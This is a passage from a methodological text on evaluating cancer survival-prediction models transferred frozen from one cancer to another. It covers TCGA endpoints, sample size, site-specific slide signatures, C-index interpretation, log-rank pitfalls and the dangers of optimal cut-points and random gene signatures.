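Leakage through the researchers is harder to prevent. TCGA's outcomes have been public for years. Anyone who has read which genes predict survival in its kidney cohort already knows something about the likely result, and writing a protocol now cannot change that. Researchers can reduce the problem by using other cohorts to judge how similar the two diseases are, or by repeating the test outside TCGA.

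### Choosing the endpoint and the horizon

Overall survival counts deaths from any cause, and disease-specific survival counts only deaths from the cancer. Progression-free survival, which TCGA calls the progression-free interval, ends when the cancer grows or returns, when a new tumour appears or when the patient dies with the cancer. In 2018, TCGA's researchers standardised these outcomes for 11,160 patients across 33 types of cancer and rated the reliability of each outcome. The ratings differ because the outcomes had different numbers of events.

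| Cancer | Patients | Deaths from any cause | Deaths from the cancer | Progression events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cell kidney | 537 | 177 | 110 | 162 |
| Liver | 377 | 132 | 80 (caution) | 185 |
| Breast | 1,097 | 151 (caution) | 83 (caution) | 145 |
| Lower-grade glioma | 515 | 125 (caution) | 113 (caution) | 192 |
| Thyroid | 507 | 16 (caution) | 7 (not recommended) | 52 |
| Prostate | 500 | 10 (caution) | 5 (not recommended) | 93 |
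| Testicular | 134 | 4 (not recommended) | 3 (not recommended) | 35 |

They recommend progression as the outcome without reservation for 29 of the 33 cancers, mainly because it happens earlier than death and median follow-up was only 22 months. They are inconsistent about overall survival in prostate cancer, allowing it with caution in one place and rejecting it in another. Rejecting it is safer because there were only 10 deaths. *Systematic identification of mutations and copy number alterations* used overall survival for every TCGA cancer except prostate, where it used recurrence detected by a blood test. Such an exception is reasonable if the protocol states it in advance.

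The recorded date of progression depends on how often a clinic examines its patients, and TCGA set no common schedule. Overall survival is the least ambiguous endpoint. Disease-specific survival depends on accurate information about causes of death, and TCGA counts most deaths with a tumour present as cancer deaths. These could include someone killed in a car accident, according to the definitions page of OShnscc, an online survival tool for head and neck cancer.

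Liu and colleagues nevertheless chose disease-specific survival, partly because they considered its labels to be of higher quality. But TCGA's researchers could usually only estimate disease-specific survival, whereas they could derive overall survival and progression fairly accurately. They advise against using disease-specific survival in six of the 13 cancers that Liu and colleagues treated as rare. TCGA recorded only three to seven deaths from the cancer in each of those six. With so few deaths, the best of 13 uninformative models would usually exceed a C-index of 0.6.

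The choice of endpoint can affect whether a real difference is detected. Breast cancers without oestrogen receptors are known to have a worse outlook than those with them. In TCGA, this difference was clear for progression (p = 0.005) and disease-specific survival (p = 0.009), but not for overall survival (p = 0.097). A researcher who chose overall survival in advance might therefore reject a good model, but if they tried every endpoint, they could report whichever looked best.

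The prediction horizon should suit both the model and the available follow-up. Half of TCGA's patients with clear cell kidney cancer were followed for less than 39 months, so a five-year result depends on a minority of them. Three years is a more realistic horizon for this cohort, even if the source model was built to predict survival at five years.

### Counting events instead of patients

To have an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio between two groups at the 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

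d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [p(1 − p) × (ln HR)²]

events, where p is the share of patients in the high-risk group. For a hazard ratio of 2 and groups of equal size, this gives 7.84/(0.25 × 0.48), or about 66 deaths. In TCGA, 21% of patients with clear cell kidney cancer and a known cause of death or survival status died of the cancer, so 66 deaths would require about 315 patients. In prostate cancer, where 2% died of any cause, it would require about 3,300.

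A cut-off from the source disease may divide the target patients unevenly. If only 10% of them fall in the high-risk group, the test requires 182 deaths instead of the 66 required with an even split. Researchers can find this proportion in advance by running the model on the inputs without opening the outcome data.

Statisticians often recommend at least 100 events for testing an existing model, and checking calibration may take more. With 100 deaths, the C-index of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.03, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.06 on either side. That is barely precise enough for even the modest aim of distinguishing a C-index of 0.56 from chance (0.5).

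### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model. Several apply to a frozen transfer. Researchers must define the outcome and its time horizon, explain how they measured the inputs, handled missing data and calculated the predictions, and describe any recalibration. They must also identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs, and justify the sample size, though the checklist sets no minimum.

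The TRIPOD+AI checklist leaves two gaps that matter for a transfer study. First, the items on standardising inputs and choosing a threshold apply only to studies that develop a model. A transfer study could therefore comply without explaining why it split patients at the target median, although the more general items on data processing and calculating predictions should lead it to report any rescaling. Second, researchers can comply by stating that they did not prepare a protocol, because the checklist covers how a study is reported, not how it is done.

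PROBAST+AI is the tool for judging how a study was conducted. When the study evaluates a model, reviewers answer 18 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool, describes the predictor questions as covering preprocessing and whether the inputs are available when doctors would use the model. The analysis questions cover sample size, missing data and leakage. Reviewers also rate whether the participants, predictors and outcome suit the intended use, so a strong result in breast cancer would not establish that a model is applicable to a kidney clinic.

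*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, another review that used the tool, rated a whole evaluation at high risk of bias if any single area was at high risk. A transfer study that chose its cut-off using the survival of the patients it was tested on could therefore be rated at high risk, even if it had matched the genes and recorded the deaths carefully.

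## Separating a change of disease from a change of hospital, platform or patient mix

A breast cancer model that does badly in kidney cancer patients at another hospital may have failed because of the disease, the hospital or both. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, laboratories measure gene activity on different machines, and some clinics see patients earlier in their illness than others. A protocol cannot remove these differences, and a single C-index from the new cohort does not show how much each matters. Researchers can learn more by running the same frozen model on several cohorts.

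### The four-way comparison

The C-indices in this table are invented. The top row is the starting point, and the four rows below it make up the comparison.

| Patients tested | Model | What has changed | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, original hospitals (held out) | Frozen | Nothing | 0.70 |
| Breast cancer, new hospital | Frozen | Hospital | 0.66 |
| Kidney cancer, original hospitals | Frozen | Disease | 0.61 |
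| Kidney cancer, new hospital | Frozen | Both | 0.58 |
| Kidney cancer, new hospital | Trained on other kidney cancer patients | Ceiling | 0.72 |

Here, moving to the new hospital lowers the model's score by 0.04 in breast cancer and 0.03 in kidney cancer, while moving to the new disease lowers it by 0.09 at the original hospitals. Most of the loss therefore comes from the change of disease. If the model had scored only 0.58 in breast cancer at the new hospital, we could have learned little about kidney cancer from its poor result in that disease.

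The performance of the model trained on kidney cancer gives a rough upper limit for what the inputs can achieve in that disease, though a model trained on few patients may fall well short of what is possible. With a limit of 0.72, the frozen model keeps about a third of the possible advantage over chance. If the limit were 0.59, the frozen model would have lost almost nothing, and the inputs would explain its poor performance.

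These comparisons need large cohorts. With 100 deaths in each of two cohorts, the difference between their C-indices has a standard error of about 0.04, so even the invented loss of 0.09 would be barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting a loss of 0.04 would require about 400 deaths in each cohort.

Kidney cancer patients from the original hospitals are often the hardest to find. TCGA may include some, because its contributing centres often supplied cases of several cancers. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, selected five centres that had each supplied cases of at least three of the same five cancers. However, few centres supplied enough patients on their own for a survival analysis.

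Researchers who can make only one of these comparisons should at least state which one. Alpers and Westphal examined 90 publications with external validation and found that about a third of the quantities the studies set out to estimate were vaguely defined.

### What a new hospital costs when the disease stays the same

Sometimes a model shows little or no loss of performance in a new cohort. Khan, Gurcan and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology-aware deep learning predicts colorectal cancer survival from whole-slide images*, trained a model on slides from 424 patients in a colorectal cancer trial to predict death within five years. They then tested it on 218 colon cancer patients from a separate cohort, SurGen. The AUC was 0.642 in the trial cohort and 0.669 in SurGen. For an ensemble they built afterwards, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.678.

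The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 66 of the SurGen patients died within five years. With that many deaths, the AUC of 0.669 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.75, which is too wide to rule out a drop of 0.05 in the model's AUC.

In breast cancer, the apparent drop in performance depends on the measure used. *Token-Level Cross-Modal Transformer with Contrastive Multi-Task Learning* (Liu and Min, 2026) trained one model to predict both tumour subtype and survival in METABRIC, a cohort of 1,981 patients, and tested it on 1,089 patients from TCGA. The cohorts came from different hospitals and also used different platforms, with METABRIC measuring gene activity by microarray and TCGA by RNA sequencing.

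| Measure | METABRIC | TCGA |
|---|---|---|
| Subtype accuracy | 79.8% | 65.8% |
| C-index for survival | 0.741 | 0.718 |

The share of patients assigned the wrong subtype rose from 20% to 34%, but the survival ranking kept 90% of its advantage over chance. One possible reason is that some subtype errors hardly affect risk. A model that confuses two aggressive subtypes may still rank the patient correctly. Subtype accuracy also falls if the boundaries between classes shift on a new platform, or if the two cohorts define the classes differently. METABRIC's six subtypes include claudin-low, which is not among the standard TCGA labels, and this may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

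The model did not transfer badly for survival, but someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it had. Looking only at the C-index would be just as misleading for a doctor choosing treatment by subtype.

Other slide models have lost much more performance. In *Semantic-Anchored Evidential Fusion for Domain-Robust Whole-Slide Survival Analysis*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on TCGA and ran them without adjustment on patients with the same cancer in two other collections, CPTAC and NLST. They compared their method with eight existing ones.

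| Cancer and test cohort | C-index, eight existing methods | C-index, Xing and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma, CPTAC | 0.40–0.53 | 0.66 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, NLST | 0.50–0.64 | 0.66 |
| Womb lining, CPTAC | 0.53–0.70 | 0.68 |
| Clear cell kidney, CPTAC | 0.56–0.65 | 0.68 |

Averaged over the four cohorts, the existing methods scored between 0.53 and 0.61. In CROPKT, the researchers chose the best model from another cancer for each target, and these models averaged 0.598. A slide model that scores 0.60 in a new disease may therefore have lost no more than it would have by moving to a new hospital. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different cancers and image networks. It probably also favours CROPKT, because of this selection and because CROPKT used only TCGA data.

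Models that don't use slides can have the same problem. The schizophrenia models that Chekroud and colleagues tested also lost most of their remaining accuracy when they were moved between trials of the same disease.

### How a hospital can stand in for the outcome

The way each hospital preserves, stains and scans tissue leaves a recognisable signature on its slides. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which site had submitted a TCGA slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 in squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the slide-based networks' performance.

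The institution a slide came from is easy to detect from the image. According to *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network trained on non-medical images were enough to identify which of more than 140 institutions supplied a TCGA slide, with 70% accuracy.

A signature becomes a problem when outcomes also differ between hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 100 patients, and the cancer progresses in 60 patients at A and 20 at B. A model that detects only the hospital gives everyone at A the same risk and everyone at B the same lower risk. There are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of one patient whose cancer progressed and one whose cancer did not. The model ranks 4,800 pairs correctly and 800 wrongly, and ties on the other 4,000. Counting ties as half, its C statistic is 0.71, even though it cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

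In TCGA, Howard and colleagues found that tumour stage differed between sites in all six cancers they examined, and that three-year progression differed in most. To measure how site differences affected published accuracy, they compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes patients from every site, with a version in which no site appears in both training and test data.

| Predicted feature | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites kept apart |
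|---|---|---|
| Three-year progression, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |

The networks could predict 56 features when sites were mixed, but could no longer detect 20 of them when the sites were kept apart. They still predicted features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade in kidney cancer, well. Predictions of survival are more vulnerable to differences between sites because survival is less closely linked to the tissue's appearance, and because stage, treatment and ancestry vary between hospitals.

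The shortcut can still work when the disease changes. If patients at one TCGA site tend to arrive late in their illness, both its breast and its kidney cancer patients may die sooner. A breast cancer model that had learned the site's signature could then separate kidney cancer patients by survival without having learned anything about tumours. A good result in kidney cancer at the original hospitals may therefore come partly from the signature, which also complicates the four-way comparison.

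Researchers can guard against this by excluding target patients who came from any hospital that supplied training data. They can also calculate the C-index only from pairs of patients at the same hospital, much as studies of several cancers can compare only patients with the same disease. In the example with hospitals A and B, using only same-hospital pairs would lower the C-index from 0.71 to 0.5.

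### Whether newer image networks still encode the hospital

Most slide models now build on foundation models, large image networks that developers train on huge collections of slides without outcome labels. One might hope that such varied training would teach them to ignore the hospital. de Jong and colleagues tested ten of them on 2,000 small patches of tissue. For each patch, they looked at the 50 most similar patches according to the network and calculated

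robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Virchow2 was the only network to score above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the output of another network, Phikon-v2, could identify the centre with 99% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest patches of that wrong type came from the same centre as the misclassified patch, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

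A larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the problem, finding shortcomings in all 20 networks it tested on tissue from 34 medical centres. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the networks' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because it had associated that hospital with healthy tissue.

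More parameters do not seem to solve the problem, though more training data may help. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve foundation models on patches chosen to look unlike the training patches. Every model lost accuracy, and those with more than about 600 million parameters did no better than mid-sized ones. But robustness rose with the amount of training data (correlation 0.69) in an earlier version of the study by Kömen and colleagues, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

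Corrections help but leave part of the signature in place:

- **Recolouring slides to a common standard.** Howard and colleagues could still identify the site with an average AUC above 0.85 after every method they tried. Kömen and colleagues combined recolouring with a statistical correction of the network's output, which reduced errors without eliminating them.
- **Adding a few slides from the new site to the training data.** *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that even the best models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained elsewhere, and that this step greatly reduced the gap. It requires labels from the new site, so the model is no longer frozen.
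- **Describing the slide in words.** Xing and colleagues had an image-and-text model answer 12 multiple-choice questions about each slide, such as how abnormal the cells looked. The answers varied much less between centres than the image features did, but by themselves they gave an average C-index of only 0.53. The good results in the table came from combining both.
- **Retraining the image network.** Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average robustness index of ten networks from 0.72 to 0.87, on a revised scale where 1 is the maximum.

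Retraining has the best evidence so far. In lymph node tissue from five Dutch centres, Phikon-v2 originally grouped patches by centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. After retraining, it did the reverse, although none of the five centres had supplied retraining data. On the same tissue, though, the index for the older network Phikon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Average scores on slide-level tasks, which include survival, rose only from 54.9 to 56.6. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that develops such networks.

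In a frozen transfer, any retraining of the image network must happen before the freeze. Developers who replace the network must also refit the part of the model that predicts survival, using the source disease, because that part was fitted to the old network's output.

### When the patients are harder to rank

The C statistic also depends on case mix, and a short calculation gives an idea of how strongly. Suppose a score x has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a logistic model with correct coefficients links it to the outcome, so that the odds of the event are proportional to exp(x). If the event is uncommon, the scores of patients who have it follow the same bell curve as everyone else's, shifted upwards by σ². The difference between a random patient with the event and one without it then has mean σ² and standard deviation σ√2, which gives

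C = Φ(σ²/(σ√2)) = Φ(σ/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 the C statistic is 0.76, and with σ = 0.5 it is 0.64. (If half the patients have the event, the figures are about 0.74 and 0.63.)

A model that predicts risk correctly at two sites might still have a C-statistic of 0.76 at a hospital that treats every stage of a cancer and 0.64 at a clinic that sees only early tumours, because early-stage patients differ less in risk. A lower C-statistic therefore doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

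A more varied patient mix can also hide coefficients that are wrong for the new population. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated this in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* by weakening a predictor's effect by a third in the new population and making the patients more varied. The C statistic stayed at 0.92, as if the model had transferred perfectly, but a model with correct coefficients would have reached 0.96.

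They recommend comparing the observed C statistic with two benchmarks. The first is the value expected if the model were correct. Researchers obtain it by simulating each new patient's outcome many times from the model's predicted probability, then calculating the C statistic for the simulated outcomes. The second is the C statistic after refitting the model's coefficients to the new patients. Nieboer and colleagues applied both benchmarks to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model's C statistic was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Three of those studies illustrate the possible explanations for such differences.

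| Study | Spread of scores relative to the original trial | Expected if the model is correct | Observed | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SKB | 1.26 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| APOE | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The model scored 0.68 in both SLIN and SKB, but for different reasons. The SLIN patients were so similar to one another that the model did about as well as it could. The SKB patients varied more and should have been easier to rank, so the model's coefficients did not fit them. In APOE, the predictors had stronger effects than in the original trial.

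A single test cannot distinguish these situations. *A Permutation Method to Assess Heterogeneity in External Validation* proposes one p-value for whether the two populations differ. In simulations, the test detected a difference in at most 3% of runs when the predictor was weakened, but in 18% to 39% when the coefficients were correct and the patients were merely more alike.

### Measuring how different the new patients are

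*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) sets out three steps: measure how closely the new patients resemble the original ones, test the model, and interpret the result in light of that resemblance.

Two methods can measure how closely two cohorts resemble each other. The first is a membership model, which uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which cohort each patient came from. If its C statistic is near 0.5, the cohorts are almost interchangeable. The second compares the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor, the weighted sum of inputs that the prediction model converts into a probability, between the cohorts. A larger standard deviation means the patients are more varied, and a different mean suggests a different overall risk.

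Debray and colleagues tried this with a model they had developed in 1,295 primary care patients to diagnose blood clots in the leg.

| Cohort | C statistic of the membership model | C statistic of the clot model |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients | – | 0.79 |
| Primary care, 791 patients | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Primary care, 1,028 patients | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Secondary care, 1,756 patients | 0.68 | 0.85 |

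The cohort of 791 was very similar to the original, so it mainly tested whether the result could be reproduced. The other two cohorts tested whether the model would work in different patients. The clot model ranked those patients better than it had ranked the original ones, which the researchers had expected because the linear predictor varied more among them.

The procedure needs some adaptation when the disease changes. A membership model that uses gene activity would distinguish breast from kidney tumours almost perfectly, but we already know that these tumours differ. Restricting the model to variables that mean the same in both diseases, such as age and length of follow-up, makes it more informative. Debray and colleagues also warn that the linear predictor is less useful for survival data, because it leaves out baseline survival. *Transdiagnostic Risk Calculator for the Automatic Detection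 of Individuals at Risk*, a validation of a psychosis model, therefore began by comparing the Kaplan–Meier curves of the two cohorts.

A narrow spread of scores is also harder to interpret after a change of disease. The kidney cancer patients may be similar in risk, or the breast cancer model may not capture how they differ, for example because the researchers replaced missing genes with breast cancer averages. The expected C statistic would be low in both cases. A model trained on kidney cancer can help distinguish the two cases. If it ranks the same patients much better, they do differ in risk and the frozen model does not capture the difference.

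## Testing whether the risk groups differ in survival

Suppose researchers run a frozen breast cancer model on 320 patients with clear cell kidney cancer, none of them from a hospital that supplied training data. The cut-off set for breast cancer puts 120 patients in the high-risk group and 200 in the low-risk group. Within five years, 52 of the high-risk patients and 48 of the low-risk patients die.

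| Years since diagnosis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients still under observation | 120 | 98 | 79 | 60 | 41 | 25 |
| Low-risk patients still under observation | 200 | 184 | 162 | 135 | 101 | 68 |
| High-risk survival | 100% | 86% | 75% | 67% | 58% | 49% |
| Low-risk survival | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

The survival curves show when the groups separate. Researchers should print the numbers at risk underneath, because the right-hand end of a curve often depends on very few people. If estimated survival in the high-risk group is 50%, one more death lowers the curve by two percentage points when 25 patients are left, but by ten when only five are left.

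If survival were the same in both groups, about 33.5 of the deaths would be expected in the high-risk group and 66.5 in the low-risk group. The log-rank statistic is 15.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The hazard ratio is 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 3.26). Because it is a relative measure, it could describe a rise in risk from 1% to 2% or from 25% to nearly 50%. The difference in survival at a fixed time is easier to use in a clinic. At three years it is 18 percentage points (8 to 28), but this does not show how survival differs at other times, and researchers could pick the year with the widest gap unless the protocol names one.

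All these figures depend on the cut-off. The C-index, which does not, is 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69), so the model ranks more than a third of comparable patient pairs wrongly, even though the two curves are clearly separated.

### When the curves cross

The log-rank test can miss a real difference if the high-risk group does worse at first and better later. Suppose two groups start with 100 patients each. In the first year, 20 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients die. Afterwards, 10 high-risk and 22 low-risk patients die. If survival did not differ between the groups, the expected number of high-risk deaths would be about 15 in each period, or 30 in total, which matches the observed total. The early excess and the later shortfall cancel out, so the statistic is close to zero even though one-year survival was 80% in the high-risk group and 90% in the low-risk group.

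If one risk group had twice the other's death rate in the first year and half the other's rate later, the hazard ratio would average the two periods and be about 1. This pattern can occur when the first group contains some very aggressive tumours and many that surgery has cured.

Researchers can use Schoenfeld residuals to check whether the hazard ratio changes over time. These compare each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that moment, and show whether the difference drifts during follow-up. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*, Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) used this check when testing whether the activity of one gene predicts survival in three cohorts of patients with glioblastoma, a brain tumour. They found no sign of a changing ratio (p between 0.11 and 0.43), although the check can miss a change when there are few deaths. If the ratio does change, researchers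 can report it separately for early and late follow-up, or compare the groups' average survival time up to a fixed time point.

### Small or unequal groups

A cut-off from the source disease may put very few target patients in one group. The usual log-rank p-value is then unreliable, because software normally calculates it with an approximation that assumes large groups. Rappoport and Shamir (2019), in *Inaccuracy of the log‐rank approximation in cancer data analysis*, warn that the result is often inaccurate. *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-Wide Studies* reports that the p-values tend to be too small when group sizes are very unequal, even with 100 patients in the smaller group.

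The standard test's p-value can be far off when the groups are small and unequal in size. *The Impact of Mutational Hotspots on Cancer Survival* compared survival between stomach cancer patients with a mutation at one position in the TP53 gene and those with a mutation at another. The standard test gave p = 0.019, while a method designed for such groups gave p = 0.299.

A permutation test avoids the approximation. Researchers shuffle the group labels among the patients, recalculate the log-rank statistic and repeat this many times. The p-value is

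p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

With three or more groups, a test for trend is more suitable than the ordinary log-rank test, because it checks whether survival worsens from one group to the next in the predicted order.

### Why a small p-value can accompany a small effect

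For two groups of equal size, the log-rank test is roughly equivalent to calculating

z = ln(HR) × √d / 2,

where d is the number of deaths, and looking up the p-value for z. The result depends on the size of the effect and on how many patients died.

| Hazard ratio | Deaths | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 100 | 0.19 |
| 1.3 | 400 | 0.009 |
| 1.3 | 1,000 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.014 |

A hazard ratio of 1.3 between two equal groups corresponds to a C-index of only about 0.53, whether the p-value is 0.19 or 0.00003. The hazard ratio of 3 has a much larger p-value than the hazard ratio of 1.3 based on 1,000 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 7.

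Donnini and colleagues show the same effect in real patients. In one cohort of 104 people with glioblastoma, of whom 92 died, the hazard ratio was 1.19 for each standard deviation of gene activity and was not statistically significant. When they added 60 patients with lower-grade tumours, the number of deaths rose to 130 and the hazard ratio barely changed, to 1.23, but it was now statistically significant (p = 0.014). In TCGA, the hazard ratio was 0.95, so the direction of the association was not the same in every cohort.

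### Searching for the best cut-off

Researchers can produce a gap between survival curves by trying every possible cut-off and reporting the one with the smallest p-value. *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* (Altman, Lausen and colleagues, 1994) examined this practice, and *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) summarises the result that a marker with no prognostic value appears significant about 40% of the time instead of 5%. When Altman corrected the p-values for two markers from a published breast cancer study, they rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06.

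Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated the problem with 109 breast cancer patients and a measure of how many tumour cells were copying their DNA. They shuffled the measurements among the patients 100 times, which removed any real link with outcome, and searched for the best cut-off each time. It was significant in 44 of the 100 shuffled datasets. After they applied a correction, five were significant, as expected by chance. The correction is

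p_corrected = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln[(1 − ε)²/ε²] + 4φ(z)/z,

where z is the normal value corresponding to the smallest p-value, φ is the normal density and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range that the search leaves out. If ε is 0.1, a smallest p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.045. In the real, unshuffled data, the best cut-off gave p = 0.007, which became 0.123.

The hazard ratio needs correcting too. In the same patients, the search gave a ratio of 2.37 (1.27 to 4.43). Holländer and colleagues shrank this to 2.10 and repeated the whole search in resampled data to get a confidence interval that accounts for it (0.74 to 5.97).

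Donnini and colleagues also searched for the best cut-off to see whether they could make their gene look prognostic. In one cohort they obtained a hazard ratio of 1.83 with p = 0.004, but the p-value rose to 0.094 after correction. In TCGA, the best cut-off made high activity of the gene look protective.

In a frozen transfer, researchers can avoid the search altogether by keeping the cut-off from the source disease or analysing the score without one.

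### Choosing the number of clusters or the endpoint

Some models produce features that researchers use to cluster patients. If they try two, three and four clusters and keep the number with the smallest log-rank p-value, they have three chances to find a difference. Three independent tests at the 5% significance level would give at least one false positive 14% of the time. The true figure is somewhat lower because the groupings overlap, but it rises as researchers try more cluster counts or clustering methods.

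No simple formula corrects for this, but a permutation test can if it repeats the selection of the number of clusters. Researchers shuffle the survival outcomes among patients, keeping each person's follow-up time and status together. In each shuffled dataset, they choose the number of clusters again by the same rule and record the resulting p-value. The corrected p-value is the proportion of shuffled datasets whose p-value is at least as small as the real one. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used this approach for predicting gene activity from breast cancer slides, re-running the identical analysis on shuffled data so that any optimism it introduced would affect both the real and shuffled results. Selection rules that combine survival with another criterion, as in the kidney cancer analysis by Fan and colleagues, need the same correction.

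Testing several endpoints raises a similar problem. The simplest solution is to name one main endpoint in the protocol and treat the others as secondary. Otherwise, researchers can use Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of endpoints, the next by one fewer, and so on. Any corrected value that is lower than the one before is raised to match it. If overall survival, disease-specific survival and progression gave p-values of 0.20, 0.03 and 0.02, the corrected values would be 0.20, 0.06 and 0.06. None would be significant, but a report that mentioned only progression would give its p-value as 0.02.

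These choices can also compound. If a useless score has a 40% chance of passing with a searched cut-off, it has a 78% chance of passing on at least one of three independent endpoints. Real endpoints overlap, so the figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, a review of imaging research, therefore corrected such results first for the cut-off search and then for the number of tests.

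### Random genes can predict survival

Even a test with no searching can mislead, because it only checks whether the groups differ more than two randomly assigned groups would. In some cancers, almost any grouping based on gene activity passes. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) showed this in 295 Dutch breast cancer patients. It first tested three gene signatures unrelated to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. All three separated the patients by survival.

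"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Of the published signatures, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival (p < 0.05), as were 26% of single genes.

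Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, repeated the test in 34 TCGA datasets, two of which combined related cancers. For each dataset, he drew 5,000 random sets of 64 genes and summarised each set by its first principal component, the weighted combination of genes that captures the most variation between patients. He then split the patients at the median of this score and applied the log-rank test. To allow for datasets with few deaths, he set the significance threshold at the p-value that 5% of completely random splits of the patients reached, rather than at 0.05.

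| Cancer | Random gene sets that separated patients | After adjusting for cell division |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma and lower-grade glioma combined | 99% | 88% |
| Clear cell kidney | 82% | 68% |
| Lower-grade glioma | 80% | 66% |
| Papillary kidney | 63% | 10% |
| Pancreatic | 43% | 6% |
| Liver | 34% | 4% |
| Breast | 21% | 14% |
| Glioblastoma | 7% | 7% |
| Ovarian | 4% | 4% |
| Colon | 3% | 1% |

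Random gene sets were significantly associated with survival more often than expected by chance in 17 of the 34 datasets and less often in seven. In clear cell kidney cancer, four in five random sets separate patients at p < 0.05, so the same result from a breast cancer model adds little evidence that the model is valid there. It would be much more informative in ovarian or colon cancer. The number of deaths cannot fully explain this difference between cancers, since most glioblastoma patients in TCGA died and random sets still reached significance only slightly more often than expected by chance.

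Researchers still present significant differences between survival curves as evidence without making this comparison. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-driven Multi-modal Multi-scale Expert Selection for Survival Prediction*, split patients at the median score of a model that uses slides and gene activity, and report a significant difference in survival between the two groups in five TCGA cohorts. One cohort combined glioblastoma with lower-grade glioma, where 99% of random sets also produce a significant difference. For cancer of the womb lining, the model's C-index was 0.76 in TCGA but 0.57 in 34 patients from another collection.

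### Why random genes work

Random genes can predict survival if many genes reflect the same underlying process. Suppose each gene has a correlation of r with that process and the genes are otherwise unrelated. The average of n genes then has a correlation with the process of

r / √[r² + (1 − r²)/n].

If each gene has a correlation (r) of only 0.3 with the process, the average of 64 genes has a correlation of 0.93 with it. Averaging cancels out the variation specific to each gene and keeps the shared signal, so it hardly matters which 64 genes a researcher picks.

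Venet and colleagues argue that in breast cancer this process is cell division. They built an index from the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA, in normal tissues. In the Dutch patients, 58% of all measured genes correlated with the index. When they removed the part of each gene's activity that the index could predict, most of the signatures' association with survival disappeared. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature was not enough to remove the association, because the activity of the remaining genes still correlated with cell division.

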